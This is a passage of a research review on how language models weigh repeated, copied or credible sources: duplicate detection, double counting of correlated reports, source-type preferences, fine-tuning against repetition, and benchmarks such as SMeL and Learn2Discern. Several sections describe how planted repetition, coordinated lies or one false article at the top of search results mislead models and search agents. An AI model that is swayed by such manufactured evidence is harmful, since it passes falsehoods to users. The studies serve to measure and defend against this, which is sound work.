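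In the simulation, the test reduced phi4's acceptance of reworded lies from 67% to 41%. The gain was modest because the judge sees two sources if the test misses even one of ten copies, which happens 61% of the time at a detection rate of 91%. That calculation assumes the test misses copies at random. To check this, the researchers had phi4 reword each of 20 articles in ten ways. The test caught all ten copies of 17 articles, so its misses were concentrated on a few originals. With this pattern of misses, phi4 accepted only 20% of the reworded lies.

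In a final experiment, the researchers inserted the claims into 15,084 real news articles, then ran the detectors on them using both the text comparison and the novelty test.

| Judge and evidence | True claims | Lies with reprints | Reworded lies | Reworded lies with invented details | Coordinated lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi4, all reports | 51% | 57% | 67% | 67% | 62% |
| phi4, one per chain | 49% | 9% | 14% | 34% | 61% |
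| Llama 3.2, all reports | 34% | 56% | 62% | 62% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2, one per chain | 24% | 7% | 9% | 25% | 30% |

The result for reprints is partly circular, because the researchers took those articles from chains that the same text detector had found. The results for reworded lies don't have this problem. Llama 3.2 relies so heavily on repetition that removing copies also lowered its acceptance of true claims by ten points.

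### Sources that coordinate

No method in these experiments stopped coordinated lies. If two outlets agree on a false story but write it separately, they leave no copied text, and each can include its own names and details. Removing copies left phi4's and Llama 3.2's acceptance of such lies almost unchanged, and the rule of two chains accepted 99% of them. The copy discount of Dong and colleagues has the same weakness when a group coordinates on only a few claims. Metales and colleagues suggest also checking agency credits, who owns the outlets and the time between publications. These signals would help link outlets with a common owner, but two separately owned outlets that plan a lie together could avoid all three.

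### Limits of the simulation

Even in the run on real articles, the judges read only the name of the outlet and one sentence. A real article offers more information, such as named witnesses, hedged wording and links to documents, and real outlets have reputations. The acceptance rates therefore measure how the judges respond to repetition when they have little else to consider, and do not predict how often a working fact-checker would be fooled.

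The judges were also small or old. Llama 3.2 and phi4 ran in compressed versions on the researchers' computers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was allowed only a small amount of reasoning. The learning results come from one model with 1.5 billion parameters. Copies affected the most capable judge least, apart from Flash, which had little room to rise. Newer models may well make the mistake less often.

### Newer models and exact probabilities

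In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested newer models for double counting, which means treating reports that share a source as if they were independent. In each of 2,976 puzzles, two sources gave three reports each on a yes-or-no question, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. The prompt also stated how strongly the errors of reports from the same source were correlated. A program can calculate the exact probability of "yes" from these numbers and compare it with the model's answer.

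The correlation covers reports that are neither copies nor fully independent. If a historian examines Harnwick's tax rolls twice and publishes both results, the second article could correct a slip in the first, so it adds some evidence, but less than another historian's article would. Shao and colleagues calculate how many independent reports would give as much evidence as three agreeing reports from one source. If that number is *w* and "yes" and "no" were equally likely at the start, the odds that the reports are right are (0.65/0.35)^*w*. The table gives the corresponding probabilities and the weight that Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5 appeared to give such a source.

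| Correlation between reports from one source | Exact worth of three agreeing reports | Probability that they are right | Worth in Haiku 5.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3.00 | 86% | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% | 2.18 |
| 1 (all agree) | 1.00 | 65% | 2.91 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but one or two puzzles. Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level, most of all when the second and third reports added no information. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, often repeated the starting probability from the prompt. The researchers also replaced some reports with word-for-word copies or paraphrases. Opus 5.5 and Sol correctly treated both kinds almost identically.

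Shao and colleagues then told the models to use only the earliest report from each source, a common remedy for double counting. This made Opus 5.5 and Sol less accurate because they followed the instruction exactly, ignoring later reports even when those added real evidence. When the reports were independent, their root-mean-square error rose from almost zero to about 21 percentage points. Haiku 5.5 also got worse when the reports were independent, but when they were fully dependent, the instruction cut its error from about 18 points to 3. Whether to count each source only once therefore depends on how closely the reports are related and on whether the model would otherwise overcount.

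The strong models' success shows that they can do the calculation once they are told which reports share a source and how closely. A newspaper reader has neither piece of information. In a smaller test, where the prompt described the correlation only in words, Opus 5.5 matched the full calculation in 319 of 998 puzzles and Sol in 435, instead of all of them. Some drop was unavoidable, because the models no longer had the information needed to calculate the exact answer.

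Opus 5.5 and Sol could also reason before answering, while Haiku 5.5 and Luna had reasoning turned off. This probably explains some of the gap. With a revised prompt to give only its answer, Haiku 5.5 matched the exact probability in 75 of 998 puzzles, down from 375.

### Two papers from one trial

Medical papers can also share a single source, as reprinted news stories do. Researchers often publish several papers on one clinical trial, such as a main report followed by an analysis of one group of patients. The later papers can add useful detail, but they concern the same patients, so they do not confirm the result as a second trial would.

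In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested whether models account for this difference. In one example, the claim was that the drug erenumab reduces the frequency of migraines, and the models started with the main report of a trial called STRIVE. The researchers then offered two more papers, a later analysis of STRIVE and the report of a separate trial called ARISE. In one task, the model had to pick the paper that added independent evidence. In another, with no memory of the first, it assessed the claim using the original report and one of the added papers, and stated whether the evidence included independent corroboration.

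OpenAI's GPT-5.5 picked the independent trial in all ten attempts for each of three such drug claims. In the second task, it marked the later paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in all five attempts for each claim. It handled exact repeats of a report correctly in all 45 attempts, and made the error only when the second paper had a different title and reported different results from the same patients.

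In other settings, too, models can recognise a problem and fail to act on it. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that models adopted supplied answers to logic problems in 93% to 100% of cases, even though they had correctly rejected the same answers when asked only to check them.

The medical result may also have a simpler explanation. The prompt for the first task included a definition of independent evidence that ruled out follow-up papers on the same trial. The standard prompt for the second task had no such definition, so GPT-5.5 may have used "independent" more loosely there, for any separate publication. When the researchers supplied the rule in the second task for one of the claims, the error disappeared.

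Instructing GPT-5.5 to group papers by trial before judging them also reduced the error, from four attempts in five to none on two further claims, and the model still gave credit to trials that really were separate. Two of the smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, kept making the error in every attempt. The study covered 14 hand-picked medical claims, only some of which tested this question. Repeated attempts at the same claim measure how consistent a model is, not how common the error is across medicine.

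Grouping papers this way is practical in medicine because most trials have a registration number that a program can match. Newspaper stories have no such number, and the agency credit that could serve as one is often among the first things an editor cuts.

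## A credible source against a repeated claim

Search results nearly always include the source of a claim, which training text seldom does. A chatbot that looks up the date of Harnwick's charter may find the archive's page, which gives 1742, and three travel sites that give 1724. It can see who published each page, and it has to choose between the date from the better source and the date that appears more often.

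### Invented people and invented registries

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested this choice on 13 publicly downloadable (open-weight) models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt showed two tables about the same invented person, building or event that differed in one entry. For example, one table gave Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987, and the model had to choose between the dates. The researchers built 7,440 such pairs and made both versions equally plausible.

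Each table's heading named an invented source, which was a newspaper, a private person, a social media account or a government office such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights. The people in the tables were also invented, so the models could not answer from memory. Inventing the sources kept the reputation of any real newspaper from affecting the result.

The measure compares the same question with and without the sources:

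source preference = *P*(answer A, with sources) − *P*(answer A, without sources),

averaged over all pairs. Suppose a model gives 1986 a probability of 50% when the tables have no sources, and 62% when the registry supports 1986 and a social media user supports 1987. Its preference for the registry is then 12 points. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, because many models favour the first or the second table whatever it contains.

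All 13 models favoured a table with any source over a table with none. Overall, they ranked governments first, then newspapers, then private people and social media users. Eleven models ranked both governments and newspapers above both kinds of individual. All 13 also leaned towards newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. The preference among newspapers disappeared when the researchers labelled the circulation figures as article IDs, so the models were responding to popularity and not just to large numbers.

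The prompts gave no way to tell who was right, so the researchers repeated the test with a third answer, "Can't be answered". But nine of the models gave that option at most about 12% of the probability.

### Two copies from one account

To test whether repetition could reverse the ranking, Schuster and colleagues set a government office against social media users in three ways. The table shows the average shift in the models' preference in each case, compared with their preference without the extra support.

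| Support for the social media version | Average shift | Version that models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 points | Social media |
| One table that names both users | 6.2 points | Government |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points | Social media |

Attributing the same table to a second user hardly mattered, but including a second copy of the table reversed the models' ranking, even when the same account had posted both copies. The models were therefore responding more to repeated text than to the number of people behind it. They also preferred an unattributed table to a government table when the prompt contained the unattributed one twice.

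The size of the effect probably depends on the task. When Metales and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 whether a claim was true, it accepted none of the claims that a single outlet had printed three times. The same model is one of the 13 here, and it favoured the repeated answer when it had to choose between two.

A warning in the prompt that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice" weakened the effect of repetition, but only the largest Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, returned to its original ranking.

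### Training a model to ignore repetition

Schuster and colleagues then tried to remove the effect by fine-tuning Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models. They kept a frozen original and trained a copy to match the original's answers to prompts without repetition, even when one table appeared twice. The training minimised

loss = 0.2 × *D*(original, no repeat ‖ copy, no repeat) + 0.8 × *D*(original, no repeat ‖ copy, with repeat),

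where *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the copy's probabilities are from the original's. The first term protects the existing preferences and the second removes the response to repetition. A final 200 steps used only the first term. The training prompts contained newspapers and private people, and the test used governments and social media users, so the model could not simply memorise the sources.

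The results below combine the fine-tuning with an instruction to assess the credibility of the sources.

| Conflict | Preference for government, before and after | Shift caused by repetition, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 29.6 → 21.5 points | 45.9 → 9.6 points |
| Government against social media | 3.4 → 9.1 points | 33.2 → 7.2 points |

The remedy removed almost four fifths of the repetition effect in both cases. It also reduced the model's preference for a government over an unnamed source by about a quarter. But its preference for governments over social media rose, perhaps because of the instruction, which had strengthened such preferences in other models. That preference was initially only 3.4 points, so very little repetition would have reversed it.

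A model trained this way might also undervalue real corroboration. Fine-tuning made the model treat two users with separate tables much more like two users named on one table. This is right if one user copied the other but wrong if each consulted a different record, and the prompts did not distinguish these cases. The researchers acknowledge that deleting duplicates would have worked just as well in their setting, where the copies were identical. Real copies usually differ in wording, and nobody has tested the fine-tuned model on those.

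### Encyclopedias, forums and fan fiction

*The SMeL (Synthetic Media Literacy) Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) used the addresses of real websites. GPT-4o wrote documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of Encyclopaedia Britannica, the *New York Times*, Wikipedia, Reddit, 4chan and a fan fiction site, along with rambling texts of unknown origin. Every prompt told the model being tested to discard less trustworthy sources.

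In the first task, only an unreliable document contained the answer, and the model was supposed to reply "I don't know". In the second, a reliable and an unreliable document gave slightly different figures, and the model had to give the reliable one. In the third, it had to write a factual summary from two such documents, leaving out facts that appeared only in the unreliable one. The table shows the error rates with 4chan as the unreliable source and, in the second and third tasks, Britannica as the reliable one. The last four are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

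| Model | Only 4chan has the answer | 4chan contradicts Britannica | Summary of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.3% | 14.7% | 46.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100.0% | 13.7% | 57.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.3% | 19.7% | 30.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 18.3% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 10.3% | 19.7% |
| Claude 3.7, without reasoning | 97.3% | 7.3% | 57.0% |
| o3-mini | 98.2% | 1.3% | 14.0% |
| o4-mini | 95.8% | 1.3% | 23.7% |
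| o3 | 99.2% | 1.3% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3% | 2.7% | 6.7% |

Model size made little difference within a family, though the larger Gemma and Llama models wrote worse summaries than the smaller ones. In Ahdritz and Kleiman's figures, reasoning clearly helped only in the second task, where two documents disagreed, although they conclude that reasoning models did much better on all three. OpenAI's o3 included facts from 4chan in its summaries twice as often as GPT-4o did, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro stood out in the first task.

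The first task may exaggerate the problem. The prompt asked the models to discard "less trustworthy" documents, but only one document was about the subject, so they had nothing to compare it with. The second task is closer to the Harnwick case, and even the weaker models usually followed Britannica in it.

The models did less well on real news. The researchers paired 413 Reuters articles with articles on the same events from unreliable sites, then inserted contradictory versions of an invented detail, such as the colour of someone's shirt, into each pair. GPT-4o failed to give the Reuters version 28.8% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 24.0%, compared with averages of 20.3% and 9.3% on the invented documents. Both articles in a pair were written as news, so their style probably gave fewer clues about which source was reliable.

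### Ratings that models give but do not follow

Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes answered "I don't know" to the news questions. When asked to explain, it wrote that the reuters.com document was more trustworthy than the other, but it had not used that document's answer. While planning a summary, it wrote that fan fiction was not a factual source, then included a grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction.

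Schuster and colleagues measured the same gap by asking their models directly which of two sources was more credible. They made 195 comparisons, 15 pairs of source types for each of the 13 models. In 139, the model stated the same preference it had shown with the tables, but more strongly. In 38, it stated the opposite preference. Asking a model which sources are more credible may therefore mislead a developer about how it handles conflicting pages.

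A model might follow the wrong source because it misjudges the source's reliability, or because it judges correctly but its judgement doesn't affect its answer. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes with a test called Learn2Discern. The model first estimates a number, such as the percentage of Americans who thought of God as a judge in 1973. It is then told that a particular news site gives another figure, and it answers again. The site's figure is the true value multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three. The 132 news sites are real, and their reliability scores combine the ratings of several organisations.

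The researchers ran nearly 670,000 trials on 13 models. They measured *source discernment* as the rank correlation between a site's reliability and how far the model moved from its first answer. It would be close to 1 if a model always moved further for a more reliable site, and 0 if reliability made no difference. Every model scored between 0.019 and 0.06. The correlation with a site's popularity was also very weak, though about twice as high (0.07 against 0.03 overall).

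Some of this weakness is reasonable, because a model that already has the right number should keep it when a good newspaper gives a wrong one. The models did so in 28% of all trials. But if they had favoured reliable sites in the other trials, the overall correlation would have been higher.

The researchers then told the models to rate each site before answering again. The models judged sources moderately well, as their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the organisations' scores. The size of the changes in their answers had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings but only 0.089 with the organisations' scores, slightly up from 0.03 without the rating step. Both causes therefore contribute, because the models' ratings are only partly right and the models only partly follow them.

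Larger and newer models were better at telling whether a claim would bring them closer to the truth, but no better at weighing sources. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps a model judge a claim, but judging a source requires knowledge of it, which training may not supply.

Some models give weight even to a source that the prompt describes as worthless. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, asked small reasoning models multiple-choice questions and added hints from a professor, a friend or a dog. In another test, the prompt stated how often the source was right. If a source picks the right one of four options with probability *r*, and otherwise a wrong one at random, its hint should change the log-odds of the suggested answer by

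ln(3*r* / (1 − *r*)).

This is the weight Dong and colleagues give a source when there are three possible wrong values. It is zero at *r* = 0.25 and negative below that. However, the Qwen and Gemma models moved substantially towards the hint even when the prompt gave the source's accuracy as 25% or zero. Warnings not to trust a quoted source reduced the effect but did not remove it.

### One false page at the top of the results

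A search agent is a model that runs its own searches and chooses which pages to read, so it has more chances to notice a conflict. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, built four invented webs with 15,476 articles on 77 sites and asked six OpenAI models 587 questions about them. The models could search and read for up to 100 rounds. In half of the runs, the researchers placed one false article at the top of the first search results and left everything else unchanged.

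| Model | Correct without the false article | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

The two smallest models, o4-mini and o1-mini, got almost nothing right in either condition. The others hardly searched more when they encountered the false article. GPT-5 made 6.45 searches and page reads per question without it and 6.61 with it. The models remained highly confident in their wrong answers.

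One question was about the maximum fine under an invented law. At least four articles on different sites gave the fine as $2.5 million, while a single false article gave it as $8.7 million and cited a study that did not exist. In one run, GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the false figure.

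Here the true claim was the repeated one, so counting pages would have helped, but a single false article at the top of the search results misled the agents. Shah and Ozgur suspect that models rely too heavily on the top result, but they did not test the false article in a lower position. They also wrote it specifically for the subject of the question, so the agents may have trusted it partly because it matched the question more closely than the true articles did. The questions were answerable, since people who used the same search tool on 50 of them were right 98% of the time without the false article and 93% with it, though this was a small sample from one of the four webs.

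*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2026) tested four commercial chatbots on 100 claims about subjects prone to misinformation. Perplexity cited the most credible sources, while GPT-4o cited unreliable sources more often on sensitive topics.

### Older and smaller models

Most of these results come from models that newer ones have replaced. The 13 models in *Whose Facts Win?* had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning, and the SMeL Test used models from 2024 and early 2025. Guo and colleagues tested newer model families, but only versions with about two or three billion parameters.

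GPT-5, from 2025, is the newest large model in both Learn2Discern and the search-agent test. In Learn2Discern, it kept a correct first answer in 92% of cases, the best result, but its source discernment was only 0.032. It was also the best of the search agents, but one false page still made it lose most of its correct answers.

Later models may do better. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored almost perfectly on Shao and colleagues' puzzles, but those prompts stated how reliable each report was, whereas the models in Learn2Discern had to judge reliability themselves.

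### Official errors and sheer volume

Ranking government sources first also favors their mistakes. Suppose the Harnwick council's website gives 1724 because a clerk copied the hotel's page. A model that ranks sources by type would then put the council's date above that of a historian who had read the tax rolls. The ranking does more harm when a government misleads on purpose, as with the scripted articles that Chinese newspapers print.

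Schuster and colleagues do not recommend the ranking they found. They consider it generally good to trust institutions, but note that lobbyists can capture institutions and that members of marginalised groups may be more credible than an official account. They also cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Few people would want a model to trust *Pravda* over Oppenheimer just because it ranks newspapers above individuals.

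Ratings of single outlets avoid this problem but can bring in the raters' own bias. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) calls the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, which researchers often use as a standard, contested and centred on the English-speaking world. Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, compared three models' ratings of 47 American and German outlets with those of experts and the public. The models' ratings agreed closely with the experts'. On American outlets, they were closer to those of people on the centre-left than to those of other political groups, which could reflect a bias in the models, real differences between outlets, or both. Learn2Discern combines several organisations' ratings, which reduces the effect of any one rater's quirks but not of a bias they share.

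The usual reply is that a model that ignores the publisher must still choose between claims, and will use a worse criterion. In these experiments, models followed repeated text, popularity or the top search result, and an operator like the Pravda network can try to manufacture all three. Ranking claims by how often they appear would not help the Harnwick historian either. Newspapers reprint official statements, so an official error is often also the most common version.

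The reply is convincing against volume, but sources can be ranked in other ways. Dong and colleagues' method scores each source on its own record, and models can use such a record when given one. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, told six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, about two villagers who forecast river levels. One had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. All six models gave the better forecaster's new forecasts 15 to 41 points more credence on a 100-point scale. Five also trusted the better forecaster more on the natural causes of local events, such as a summer fever, but hardly more on explanations that involved spirits.

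The limit makes sense, since a source's good record on river levels is weak evidence that it is reliable about spirits. Neither a ranking by source type nor a single score for a whole encyclopedia can distinguish between subjects in this way. A source's type is therefore a reasonable starting point, but its record on the subject should replace it once that record is available. A small-town archive, however, may have no such record to show the model.
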